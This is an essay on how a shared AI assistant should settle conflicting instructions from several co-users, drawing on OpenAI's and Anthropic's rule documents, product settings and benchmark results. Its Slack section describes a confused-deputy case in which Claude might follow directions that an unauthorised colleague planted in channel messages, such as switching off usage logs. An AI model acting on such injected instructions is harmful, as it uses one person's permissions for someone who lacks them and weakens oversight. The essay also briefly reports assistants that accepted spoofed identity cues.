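# Should social power affect whose instructions a shared AI assistant follows?

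## Shared assistants and the forms of social power

A shared assistant is an AI assistant that takes instructions from several people. Families share one through a smart speaker or a common account, work teams through a chat channel, and friends through a group conversation. Its co-users, the people who may instruct it, sometimes make conflicting requests. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for a single user but came to involve other people. Thirty-eight of the studies date from 2026. The failures reported include assistants that obeyed the lower-ranking of two people and assistants that settled conflicting requests inconsistently.

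Some of these conflicts happen at home. For example, two housemates might share an assistant that controls their flat's only thermostat, and one asks for 18°C at night while the other asks for 22°C.

A manager might tell a team's assistant to hold a software release until Monday, while an engineer tells it to publish the release tonight because it fixes a fault that customers keep reporting. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar conflict in Muses-Bench, its set of tests for models that serve several users. In that example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates to a personal blog.

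Five friends are planning a trip with an assistant in their group chat. Two want the coast, two want the mountains, and the fifth, who has offered to pay the deposit, tells the assistant to book a hotel in a city. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) listed trips among the likely uses when OpenAI began to let people add up to 20 others to a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI has since started to close the feature. According to its help page *Group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody new could join a group after July 9, 2026, and the existing chats become read-only.

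In each case, someone could cite a difference between the people as a reason for the assistant to side with them: the manager's position, the friend's deposit, perhaps one housemate's name on the lease or the other's poor health. Social power is people's ability to get their way through rank, ownership, money or other people's dependence on them. It may usually affect how much a person's instructions count, but whether it should is a separate question.

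### Instructions and interests

A principal is someone an agent acts for and whose instructions the agent gives weight to. The term comes from law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

AI developers have adopted the term "principal". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, lists three types of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. An operator, which OpenAI calls a "developer", is the company or person who sets up an assistant and configures it for others. A bystander is someone whom the assistant affects but who has no standing to instruct it, such as a guest asleep in the cold living room or a customer waiting for the repaired software.

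One person can hold more than one of these roles. Askell and colleagues define operators and users by their role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity they are. The housemate was the heating assistant's operator when she installed it and wrote its standing instructions. When she asks for 18°C on a Tuesday night, she is a co-user like the other housemate.

Askell and colleagues also separate the people whose instructions Claude should weigh from the people whose interests it should weigh. They want Claude, when negotiating for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. In a shared setting, a person's instructions may carry little weight while their interests carry a lot, or the reverse. A baby in the flat gives no instructions about the heating, yet a cold bedroom may harm her more than anyone else. A manager's decision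 about the release may bind the team, but that does not make her convenience more important than the engineer's.

Much of the thinking about loyal agents does not address this situation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) deals with agents that must stay loyal to one principal while talking to somebody else, such as a procurement agent facing a vendor. It criticises existing agent tests for merging the principal and the other speaker into one user. A procurement agent can be loyal by taking its principal's side against the vendor, but the two housemates are both principals, so loyalty alone does not settle whose side their assistant should take. The law offers limited help. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the observation that agency law concentrates more on an agent's duty to a given principal than on conflicts among principals.

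### The four grounds

Rank is a recognised position of authority over other people's work or conduct, such as a manager's over a team or a parent's over a young child. Ownership is a property right in the assistant's device or account, or in the thing that the instruction affects. These can belong to different people, as when a tenant's smart speaker controls a landlord's boiler. Payment means bearing the cost of the subscription or the task. Vulnerability is greater exposure to harm, or dependence on the assistant or its other users, because of age, illness, disability or poverty.

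Rank, ownership and money give a person power, while vulnerability usually marks a lack of it and often gives power to someone else. For example, a carer can get her way with a man who cannot manage without her. Anyone who wants vulnerability to affect whose instructions the assistant follows is therefore asking it to counteract differences in power.

Payment has already affected what people sharing an assistant receive. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Group chats in ChatGPT*, explained that each reply used the models available on the plan of the person ChatGPT was answering and counted towards that person's limit. A subscriber could therefore get a reply from a better model than a friend on the free plan, but got no extra say in group decisions, such as where to go on holiday.

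Often the grounds apply to the same person. The founder of a small firm may outrank everyone, own the equipment and pay the bill, so an assistant can follow her without deciding which of these matters. The grounds apply to different people in a rented flat where a mother pays for the subscription, the landlord owns the device, and the grandmother depends on it for her medicine reminders and the heating in her room. The mother wants the temperature down to save money, the landlord wants it high enough to protect the pipes, and the grandmother wants it higher still. Even rank is unclear, because the mother runs the household but the grandmother raised her.

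### What a ground can do

A ground could "count" by setting the scope of a person's authority, adding weight to their instructions, giving those instructions precedence or giving the person a veto. These options produce different temperatures even for the two housemates.

A scope of authority is the set of matters a person is entitled to decide. If the thermostat controls only one housemate's bedroom, and that bedroom is hers to decide about, the assistant follows her request for 18°C and disregards the other housemate's request for 22°C. Her requests get no priority outside that room. Yang and colleagues build one of their tests on this pattern, using a list of the people who may see each confidential resource. For example, a human-resources director can get the salary figures but an engineer cannot. The list is independent of rank, so a chief executive who was not on it would also be refused.

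A weight is a number saying how much one person's preferences count when the assistant combines several people's. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, the assistant looks for the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves person *i*, and wᵢ, which is never negative, is that person's weight. Suppose that each housemate's discomfort grows with the square of the distance between the actual temperature and the preferred one. The best setting is then the weighted average of the two requests. Equal weights give 20°C. If the housemate who wants 18°C has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, the answer is (3 × 18 + 1 × 22) / 4 = 19°C. The person with less weight still moves the result.

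Under a precedence rule, the higher-placed person's instruction always wins a conflict, so the answer is 18°C however much the other housemate minds. Yang and colleagues treat precedence as a hard constraint on the sum above. When two requests clash, the assistant may not grant the junior person's request at the expense of the senior person's.

Weight and precedence are easy to confuse when the choice is yes or no. If the manager has a weight of 3, each engineer has a weight of 1, and everyone cares equally about the release, the manager prevails over one or two opposing engineers but loses to four. If she had precedence, she would prevail no matter how many engineers opposed her.

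A veto lets someone block an action but not choose another. A housemate who can veto any temperature above 21°C can rule out 22°C but cannot impose 18°C. Yang and colleagues' meeting-scheduling test includes something like a veto. The participants have equal weights, but a required attendee who is busy at a given time rules that time out.

An argument for one of these powers may not justify the others. A manager's responsibility for a product is a good reason to let her set its release date, but not to give her tastes triple weight when the assistant orders the team's lunch. Paying the deposit might entitle the fifth friend to refuse an expensive hotel without entitling him to pick the city. The landlord's ownership plausibly justifies control over whether anyone may rewire the device, but it is much harder to see how it would justify control over the temperature of the grandmother's bedroom.

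### One "user" role for several people

Even a group that agreed on all of this would have trouble conveying it to a chat model, which receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models' behaviour, the label determines how much authority a message has, and all end users share the label "user". Yang and colleagues distinguish three possible formats.

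| Format | Roles in the message list | Where the housemates' requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Single user | system, user, assistant | There is room for one person's request |
| Several users, serialized | system, user, assistant | Both requests go into the user message as text, with a name attached to each |
| Several native roles | system, user A, user B, assistant | Each request has a role of its own |

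None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had separate roles for several end users, so they used the serialized format. They marked the speakers in three ways: with the word "says", with a colon, and with XML tags.

Training reinforces the single-user pattern. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of a prompt *x* and a reference response *y*, which gives it one distribution of responses, p(y | x), for the whole conversation. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a second model learns a reward r(x, y) that is higher for the response they preferred. The reward is a single number with no term for whose preference it reflects, so a reply that pleases one housemate and angers the other still gets one score. Chen and colleagues call the wider habit of organising information and authority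 around one primary user the "single-user assumption".

A name in the serialized format is just text, so anyone who can type a message can type someone else's name. Chen and colleagues found reports of long-lived assistants that accepted superficial identity cues as proof of ownership, and of voice assistants that mistook a similar-sounding speaker for the main user. If the names are missing, the thermostat dispute looks like one person changing their mind. The *Model Spec* lets a later message supersede an earlier one at the same level of authority, so the assistant would follow the last housemate to speak.

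Native roles would make it clearer who asked for what, but they would not provide a rule for choosing between 18°C and 22°C. Nearly all the models Yang and colleagues tested followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed.

### The main positions

One answer is to copy the group's existing hierarchy. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system in which a mediating model receives a fixed authority level for each user and may not change it. In its worked example, a user with authority 10 wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely", and a user with authority 4 wants "Best regards". The mediator follows the first user's request and defers the second's. A third user, also at level 4, wants at least three bullet points, and this request can stay because it conflicts with neither of the others. The project page for *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* likewise suggests giving a chief executive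 a higher weight than an intern. This approach is attractive because people in an organisation already know who decides, and an assistant that departed from the hierarchy would give subordinates a way round their managers. But Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce imbalances of power.

Treating co-users as equals suits the friends better, since none of them has authority over the rest. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for coordinating agents that belong to different principals, points out that no one can resolve a disagreement by fiat when the principals are independent. Equality is less persuasive where one person bears the consequences or the blame. For example, the manager will have to answer for a bad release, even though an engineer who outvoted her may not have to.

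Others would favour the weaker party because powerful people have other ways to get what they want. A shared assistant can also add to their advantage. Chen and colleagues describe account holders who used visible chat histories to check whether others were keeping the rules, and co-users who responded by deleting their histories or moving to private accounts. Parents also read their children's prompts. However, an assistant would have to work out who is weak from a few lines of text, and people can lie about weakness as they can about rank. A more modest version sets a protective limit, meaning a minimum of safety, privacy or wellbeing that no co-user's instruction may breach. Some other rule then governs everything above that minimum.

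The remaining option is to let whoever configures the assistant decide. The model then doesn't have to guess, and this comes close to what Yang and colleagues recommend for real use. They want authority to come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and users to have a chance to contest the assistant's decisions. Without those conditions, this option may restore the power of the person who owns the device or pays the bill, who is often the one configuring the assistant. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. The housemate who installs the heating assistant could write a rule in her own favour, and the other might never learn that this rule is why the flat is always at 18°C.

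## What developers' rules and product settings say about several users

The assistant would follow the housemate's hidden rule because AI developers tell their models to put an operator's instructions ahead of a user's. OpenAI's published ranking puts all end users on one level, where a later instruction replaces any earlier one that conflicts with it. Anthropic's published constitution also gives all users equal trust by default, but it lets an operator put different users in charge of different matters.

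### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower level, and OpenAI calls this order the chain of command. In the shared flat, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Who issues the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Never help one person seriously injure another |
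| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Apply stricter content rules because this user is 15 |
| Developer | The operator | Keep the flat between 16°C and 21°C at night |
| User | Any end user | Set the heating to 22°C |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that people can override without saying so | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Nobody: this covers web pages, tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | A heating blog's advice to switch the boiler off overnight |

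The model first gathers every instruction that might apply, including those in the Model Spec and those in the ordinary text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The application sets a message's role and the model cannot change it, so a person's position outside the conversation makes no difference. A chief executive who types into the chat window has user-level authority, so her instructions rank below those in a developer message written by a junior engineer.

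Next, the model discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, has been superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. It should follow the rest. An instruction can conflict with a higher-level one by going against its purpose alone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up to provide recipes and cooking advice, without mentioning sport. If a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should steer the conversation back to food.

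Suppose the housemate who configured the heating has capped the night temperature at 21°C. She asks for 18°C, and then the other housemate asks for 22°C. His request breaks the cap, so the model discards it and sets 18°C, even though he spoke later. If the cap were 23°C, both requests would be within the cap, and the rule about later messages would decide between them.

An operator can also rank users in its developer-level instructions. If a firm writes that the manager's instructions on release dates take priority, the model should ignore an engineer's request to publish early because it conflicts with a higher-level instruction. The engineer keeps ordinary user-level authority over everything else. The chain of command allows such a rule but doesn't require it.

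OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict end users too much to do worse in an open market. That is plausible when a person who dislikes the rules can switch to another app, but much less so for a shared assistant, because the person who chose it may not be the one who suffers from its rules. An engineer cannot pick a different release assistant from the rest of her team, and the second housemate would have to replace the thermostat or move out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few", but the chain of command can leave one person in a household with all the developer-level control.

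OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. The changes of August 18, 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, mainly concern relationships with teenagers, false premises in questions and models' descriptions of their own abilities, and none deals with several users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that a larger revision on October 29 reorganised the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged". His judgement is good evidence that the order of the levels survived, but weaker evidence about the exact wording of the rule on later messages.

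### The last speaker wins

In the October 2025 wording, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts the earlier message, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, such as by changing the context of the request. Applied literally to two co-users, this rule makes the assistant follow whoever spoke last. For example, if the manager tells the assistant at four o'clock to hold the release until Monday and the engineer tells it at five to publish tonight, the assistant prepares to publish. The software then goes out unless the manager is still at work to see this and repeat her instruction.

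The rule makes sense when one person asks for 18°C and later for 22°C, because she is entitled to change her mind. But if someone else asks for 22°C, that person cancels her instruction simply by speaking later, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

Under this rule, it also doesn't matter how many users agree. If four friends choose the coast, the fifth can still redirect the assistant to the city with one more message. The rule doesn't depend on rank or money, but it favours people who have the time and confidence to keep repeating themselves. A grandmother who goes to bed at nine, for example, cannot answer a message that her daughter sends at ten.

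Long conversations give recent speakers another advantage. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts part of it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant information. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts the model can still see. If friends agreed on a budget in March and nobody has mentioned it since, the assistant might no longer have any record of it in June.

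The rule also depends on each request arriving in its own message. In the serialized format that Yang and colleagues used, an application puts several people's requests into a single user message, so there is no later message and the rule does not determine which request to follow.

The way an application marks the speakers may matter even more. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to text inside quotation marks, XML and certain other formats, because such text often comes from outside the conversation and may contain malicious instructions. Yang and colleagues used XML tags as one of their three ways to mark speakers. On a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, a model should treat every request inside those tags as information, not an instruction. An operator who doesn't know the rule could accidentally leave every speaker without authority to instruct the assistant. To prevent this, the operator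 can state in the developer message that the tagged requests carry the authority of the users who wrote them.

### Intent, memory and the unclear case

A sensible model would not always apply the later-message rule literally. OpenAI wants its models to interpret instructions by their spirit as well as their wording, and to consider the likely goals of developers, users and third parties. They should look for conflicts that nobody has pointed out, and resolve them according to the higher-level authority and the overall purpose of the situation. If the source of an instruction is unclear, or the instruction does not fit what the user seems to want, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. If a model can see that two colleagues disagree about a release, it has good reason to ask before publishing, because customers may install the new version within minutes.

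If the assistant asks in the team's channel whether to go ahead, it still has to determine whose answer counts. The engineer can reply "yes" before the manager has read the question. If the manager then replies, both answers would have user-level authority, and the later-message rule would apply to them as it did to the original requests.

OpenAI considers a second listener in one example. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and OpenAI prefers an answer that avoids spoiling the belief, partly because the user may be a parent listening with a child. The model should care about the child's feelings, but the child has not given it a competing instruction, so the example does not show what the assistant should do when two people both want to direct it.

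The October 2026 revision discourages models from guessing what an absent person would decide. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says the model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice already made. By the same reasoning, an assistant could remind the engineer that the manager asked for a delay, but it could not publish based on a prediction that she would have agreed by Monday.

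The same revision contains new guidance on memory, which matters when one person uses the assistant far more than the others. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, explains that preferences the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. For example, an assistant might have learned over several months that the account holder likes a cool flat, but it may not use that memory to refuse her housemate's request for 22°C. She would have to object or write a developer-level rule. The model should also avoid turning a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. This guidance gives less frequent users some protection, because the assistant's familiarity with one person does not give her instructions priority.

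Familiarity also creates a privacy problem. KIberblick describes OpenAI's example of a woman who once told the model she was pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. OpenAI calls this principle "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for one setting may be unsuitable in another. A shared assistant constantly moves between settings. It could use what the grandmother says about her health to choose a temperature for her room, but she may not want it to tell her grandson her diagnosis when he complains about the heat.

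### Tasks that need permission

In a task with several steps, the first speaker can have the advantage instead of the last. OpenAI requires the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. This scope limits the assistant, unlike a scope of authority, which limits a person. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget, use of the user's saved travel account and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether this is right.

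Once they have agreed, the model must keep to the scope unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. OpenAI allows no other exceptions, even for a step that appears to be in the user's interest. Suppose the fifth friend starts the hotel booking with a limit of €500, and another friend then tells the assistant to spend €700. Under the later-message rule, the assistant would spend €700, but under the scope rule it must first get the fifth friend's approval. The scope rule is more specific, so the better reading is that the €500 limit stands until the fifth friend approves a change.

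That protects a payer who started the task, but not one who joins later. If another friend had begun the booking and agreed on €700, the fifth friend could ask for a lower limit, but under a strict reading of the rule, only the friend who began the task could approve it. OpenAI presumably wrote the rule with a single user in mind, who usually both starts a task and pays for it.

OpenAI also wants models to choose actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and non-users. A model asked to delete old promotional emails might suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any it misjudged. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision moved this principle from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly tell the model to set it aside. He regrets the change but relays an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that users could already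 do this in practice. The change creates a further problem when several users share an assistant, because the engineer could tell it to skip its usual precautions and, on a literal reading, would be waiving them for the manager and the customers too.

### Principals in Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies less on fixed levels. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to trust its principals roughly in the order Anthropic, operators, users, but say this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some of that trust, and users have certain protections that operators cannot remove.

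As in OpenAI's system, trust depends on a person's role in the conversation. Claude should treat an operator's messages like those from a fairly trusted employer, and a user's messages like those from a fairly trusted adult member of the public who is using the operator's product. Anthropic's authority belongs to its official decision-making processes, so an Anthropic employee does not have that authority when she chats with Claude.

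Operators can raise or lower the trust that Claude gives users. For example, an operator can tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs, or to trust them as much as it trusts the operator, but no more. An operator can also stop users from changing the language Claude replies in. A firm could therefore give its manager operator-level trust and leave its engineers at the default, if Claude had a way to tell them apart.

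The constitution says that if an operator explains how to prioritise several users and what authority each one has, Claude should generally act accordingly. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another in charge of allocating its resources. Askell and colleagues compare such arrangements with the norms of complex human organisations.

This gives each person a scope of authority, which suits the software team better than a single ranking would. The manager could decide when a release goes out while the engineer decides which technical repair it contains. If the manager tried to choose the repair, Claude could treat her message as a suggestion, even though she is the engineer's boss. This division works less well when a decision falls within two people's areas. A designer might want a feature that doubles the project's computing costs, and the person in charge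 of resources might refuse to pay for it. People in a firm would take the dispute to a shared boss or negotiate. An assistant can do this only if someone has told it who that boss is or how to bring the two people together.

The passage also depends on the operator having written instructions about how to treat different users. Without them, the two housemates are users with the same default trust, and their roles don't determine whether Claude should set the temperature to 18°C or 22°C.

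Under the constitution, if one operator instruction is more permissive and another is more cautious, Claude should follow the cautious one. The constitution doesn't extend this rule to disagreements between users. If an operator did, the assistant would hold the release until Monday, whether the manager or the engineer asked for the delay. This would give anyone on the team something close to a veto over risky actions. But delay does harm too, since customers would keep running into the fault over the weekend. It's also not obvious which temperature is the cautious one when one housemate is worried about the bill and the other about her health.

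### Protections that operators cannot remove

Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they cannot override some of its duties to them. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should at least refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information. It should not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. Askell and colleagues also rule out demeaning users in ways they would not want, deceiving them against their interests, and helping with illegal acts against them, such as unlawful discrimination or unauthorised data collection.

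These duties change the case of the hidden heating rule only slightly. The housemate who configured the assistant can still keep the flat at 18°C. When the other housemate asks for 22°C, Claude should tell him that it cannot set that temperature. He then knows that a restriction exists and can ask her about it, but Claude does not have to tell him who wrote it. If she had told Claude to pretend that the boiler was broken, Claude should refuse.

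OpenAI similarly commits to letting people who use its own consumer products see the important rules behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Model Spec. It encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to do the same, but does not require it. An employee may therefore have a weaker claim to know the rules when she uses a workplace assistant than when she uses ChatGPT at home.

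Anthropic's list protects users from operators but does not directly address one user who wants to turn the assistant against another. If the second housemate asks Claude to trick the first into paying more than her share of the bill, the first housemate has to rely on Claude's general duties to be honest and avoid harm. Those duties may well be enough, because they cover everyone Claude deals with, but they are less specific than the protections against operators.

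People who are not principals have no authority over Claude, although it should still treat them with decency and care. It should regard their instructions as information. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user sharing an email that contains instructions. Claude should not simply obey the email, but it should take those instructions into account when working out what its principals would want. Suppose a housemate forwards a message in which the landlord demands at least 15°C to stop the pipes from freezing. The landlord is still not a user, but his warning may be the best reason for Claude to question a request for 10°C, because neither housemate wants a burst pipe.

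### How ChatGPT group chats divided control

Companies also distribute control when they design a product, and these choices take effect before a model weighs any instructions. OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025. According to its launch announcement, members could generally remove one another, except for the group's creator, who could only leave voluntarily. Members could also write instructions for ChatGPT that applied only to that group.

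No one could remove the creator, but this did not give her requests priority over anyone else's. It could still matter in a quarrel, because members could remove one another. Someone who preferred the coast, for example, could end a disagreement by removing the people who preferred the mountains, but could not remove the creator.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT's personal memories about members out of group chats, and ChatGPT formed no new memories from what people wrote there. When a member added people to an existing private conversation, ChatGPT made a copy for the group and left the original private. These settings protected each member's privacy from the others without ranking anyone. They also prevented ChatGPT from favouring the member it had the most memories about.

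Each reply used the plan of the person ChatGPT was answering, so it had to be addressed to someone. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow the conversation and judge when to reply, although members could also call on it by name. If five friends argued about a destination and ChatGPT offered a compromise, the reply served all of them, but the billing rule still required ChatGPT to be answering one person. The choice of person had little effect on the friends' authority, but it affected which model replied and who had fewer replies left.

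Age worked differently. If a group included anyone under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for all its members. Everyone in a group reads the same reply, so ChatGPT could not show a milder version only to a 15-year-old. With four adults and one teenager, a weighted average would have left most of the sensitive material in place for the teenager to read. Parents could also switch group chats off for their children.

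The rule protected the teenager by restricting what ChatGPT would discuss while she was in the chat. It gave her no more say over anything else, so her vote for the mountains counted the same as before. The adults could avoid the restriction by starting another chat without her. The age setting also fits the chain of command, since OpenAI can set system-level rules that vary with a user's age, and neither operators nor users can override them.

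### Personal credentials in Slack

Anthropic tied authority more closely to individual accounts when it brought Claude Code, its programming agent, to the workplace chat service Slack in December 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation at launch, a workspace administrator installed the app, and members invited Claude into the channels where they wanted it. Anyone who gave Claude a programming task did so through their own Claude account, and the work counted towards their own plan's limits. Claude could reach only the code repositories that person had connected.

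A person's credentials therefore set the scope of their authority. An engineer who had connected the repository could ask Claude to change the code, but a manager who had never connected it could not, however senior. Rank mattered only if the firm had already built it into its permissions. As a result, Claude didn't need to work out from the conversation who was in charge, and nobody could gain access to a repository by claiming a false job title in a message.

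Credentials are less useful for choosing between two people who both have them. Two engineers with access to the same repository could each ask Claude for a change that undoes the other's, and both would be acting within their permissions. The firm's usual code review might catch the conflict before either change took effect, but the reviewer would then be making the decision.

Someone without the right credentials may still be able to direct Claude through another user's request. Claude read other messages in the same thread or channel to understand a request, and Anthropic warned that it might follow directions in those messages and advised people to use it only in Slack conversations they trusted. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix the fault the team has been discussing, and a colleague without access to the repository has written earlier that the fix should also switch off the usage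 logs. Claude might do both under the engineer's credentials. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them.

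## What models do when users of different rank disagree

An operator can tell the model that the manager decides release dates, but this rule helps only if the model applies it when an engineer objects. Researchers have tested this mainly with simulated office workers. The best models usually pick the right instructions when told who outranks whom, while weaker ones make many mistakes. Some models also react to job titles, apparent expertise and the order of requests without being told that these should matter.

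### A simulated office

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench. Each member of its simulated staff has a job, a temperament, an attitude to security and an authority level from 1 to 10. Interns are at level 1, junior staff at 2, senior specialists at 4, managers at 6, vice-presidents at 8 and top executives at 9 or 10.

In the main task, two to ten people make requests at once, and the model has one turn to respond. It should satisfy all compatible requests and follow the person with more authority when two conflict. It should also put the company's goals and security ahead of personal side requests. In the example with the chief executive and the engineer, the model should carry out the halt, draft a company-wide announcement of it and refuse the engineer's requests. This case is easy because following the higher-ranking person also serves the company's interests.

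Yang and colleagues score the choice of requests separately from the work. To test the choice, they used 304 scenarios in which the model lists the requests it accepts and refuses. If A is the set it accepts and V is the set it should accept, its score is

F₁ = 2 × |A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|),

where |A ∩ V| is the number of requests in both sets. The score is 1 when the sets are identical. It falls when the model accepts a request it should refuse, and also when it refuses one it should accept.

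Suppose a software team makes five requests. The manager wants to hold the release until Monday, and the engineer wants to publish it tonight. Their colleagues ask for release notes, a summary of the fault and a new icon, none of which conflict with the other requests. The model should accept every request except the engineer's. If it accepts only the manager's, its F₁ score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.40. If it accepts all five, including both release dates, its score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89. So when most requests are compatible, a model can get a high F₁ score without resolving the conflict, and a low one if it follows only the highest-ranking user.

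Yang and colleagues tested the model's full responses in another 1,298 scenarios. A program checked simple requirements, such as a limit of 100 words. Execution accuracy is the share of requirements met, so a response that meets three out of four scores 75%.

The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100. Its last three columns come from separate tests of access control and meeting scheduling.

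| Model | Choosing requests (F₁) | Execution accuracy | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 (Anthropic) | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
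| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Newer models do not always choose better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing requests, far above its successor, GPT-5.2. Like the model that followed only the manager, GPT-5.2 lost many of its points by leaving out requests it could have satisfied, so its lower score doesn't mean it sided with junior staff. It accepted only 45.8% of the requests it should have accepted and found exactly the right set in 11.2% of scenarios.

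Some models choose the right request but carry it out badly. Qwen3-4B-IT, a small model from Alibaba, scored 83.8 on choosing requests but only 57.9 on execution. A model like this might choose the manager's request and still write a report twice as long as she asked for.

Disagreement between users lowered execution accuracy much more in some models than in others. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 on compatible requests to 86.8 on conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2. Claude-Haiku-4.5's fell further, from about 86 to 62.

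However, the disagreement may not explain the whole fall. Yang and colleagues gave four older models only the top-ranked users' requests from the scenarios with conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8, so the other users' requests had probably been lowering their scores. Removing those requests didn't help GPT-5.2, which hardly changed, or Claude-Sonnet-4.5, which did 7.1 points worse.

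### Secrets and meetings

The access-control task tests whether a model gives restricted information only to people on a list. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never revealed anything to the wrong person, but it served authorised people only 60.4% of the time. Claude-Sonnet-5 was more helpful to authorised people, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

GPT-5.2 was also less likely to give authorised users the information they asked for when other people were in the conversation. When Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers, the rate at which it served authorised users rose by 39.2 points. In a shared chat, an HR director might therefore fail to get the salary figures because an engineer had also asked for them.

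In the scheduling task, even GLM-5.3, the best model, failed to arrange a valid meeting in about a fifth of cases. With the same calendars, four models did 15 to 32 points better when a single organiser spoke for all the participants. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of several people.

### Written policies and permission checks

Yang and colleagues also tried two possible remedies. One was a written policy that gave the model a verified register of everyone's role and authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The other was a filter that removed all but the top-ranked users before the model saw any requests. They tested the policy on four models and the filter on two.

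| Model | Change with a written policy | Change with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 | +15.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | −5.8 | Not tested |

The numbers are changes in execution accuracy, in points. The written policy clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude-Sonnet-4.5, while its effects on the other two models could be due to chance. Operators should test even a careful policy on the model their team will use, because a longer explanation of who decides can make the responses worse.

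The filter gave GPT-4o-mini its largest improvement, but it also deleted every request from lower-ranked people, even those that caused no conflict. In the software team, it would delete the designer's icon along with the engineer's release date. Yang and colleagues used the filter to diagnose errors and do not offer it as a working access system. A more useful check would block only the actions a person has no authority to order, as Claude Code did in Slack when it used each person's own credentials.

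Yang and colleagues also ran a test that separated authority from job titles. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority came from owning the task. In 294 of 368 scenarios, that person was an intern or another junior employee. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B did about as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's execution accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority despite being told not to.

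In a team that divides decisions by subject, most of these models could let a junior engineer overrule a director on security, but an operator can't be sure that all of them will.

### Obedience as the right answer

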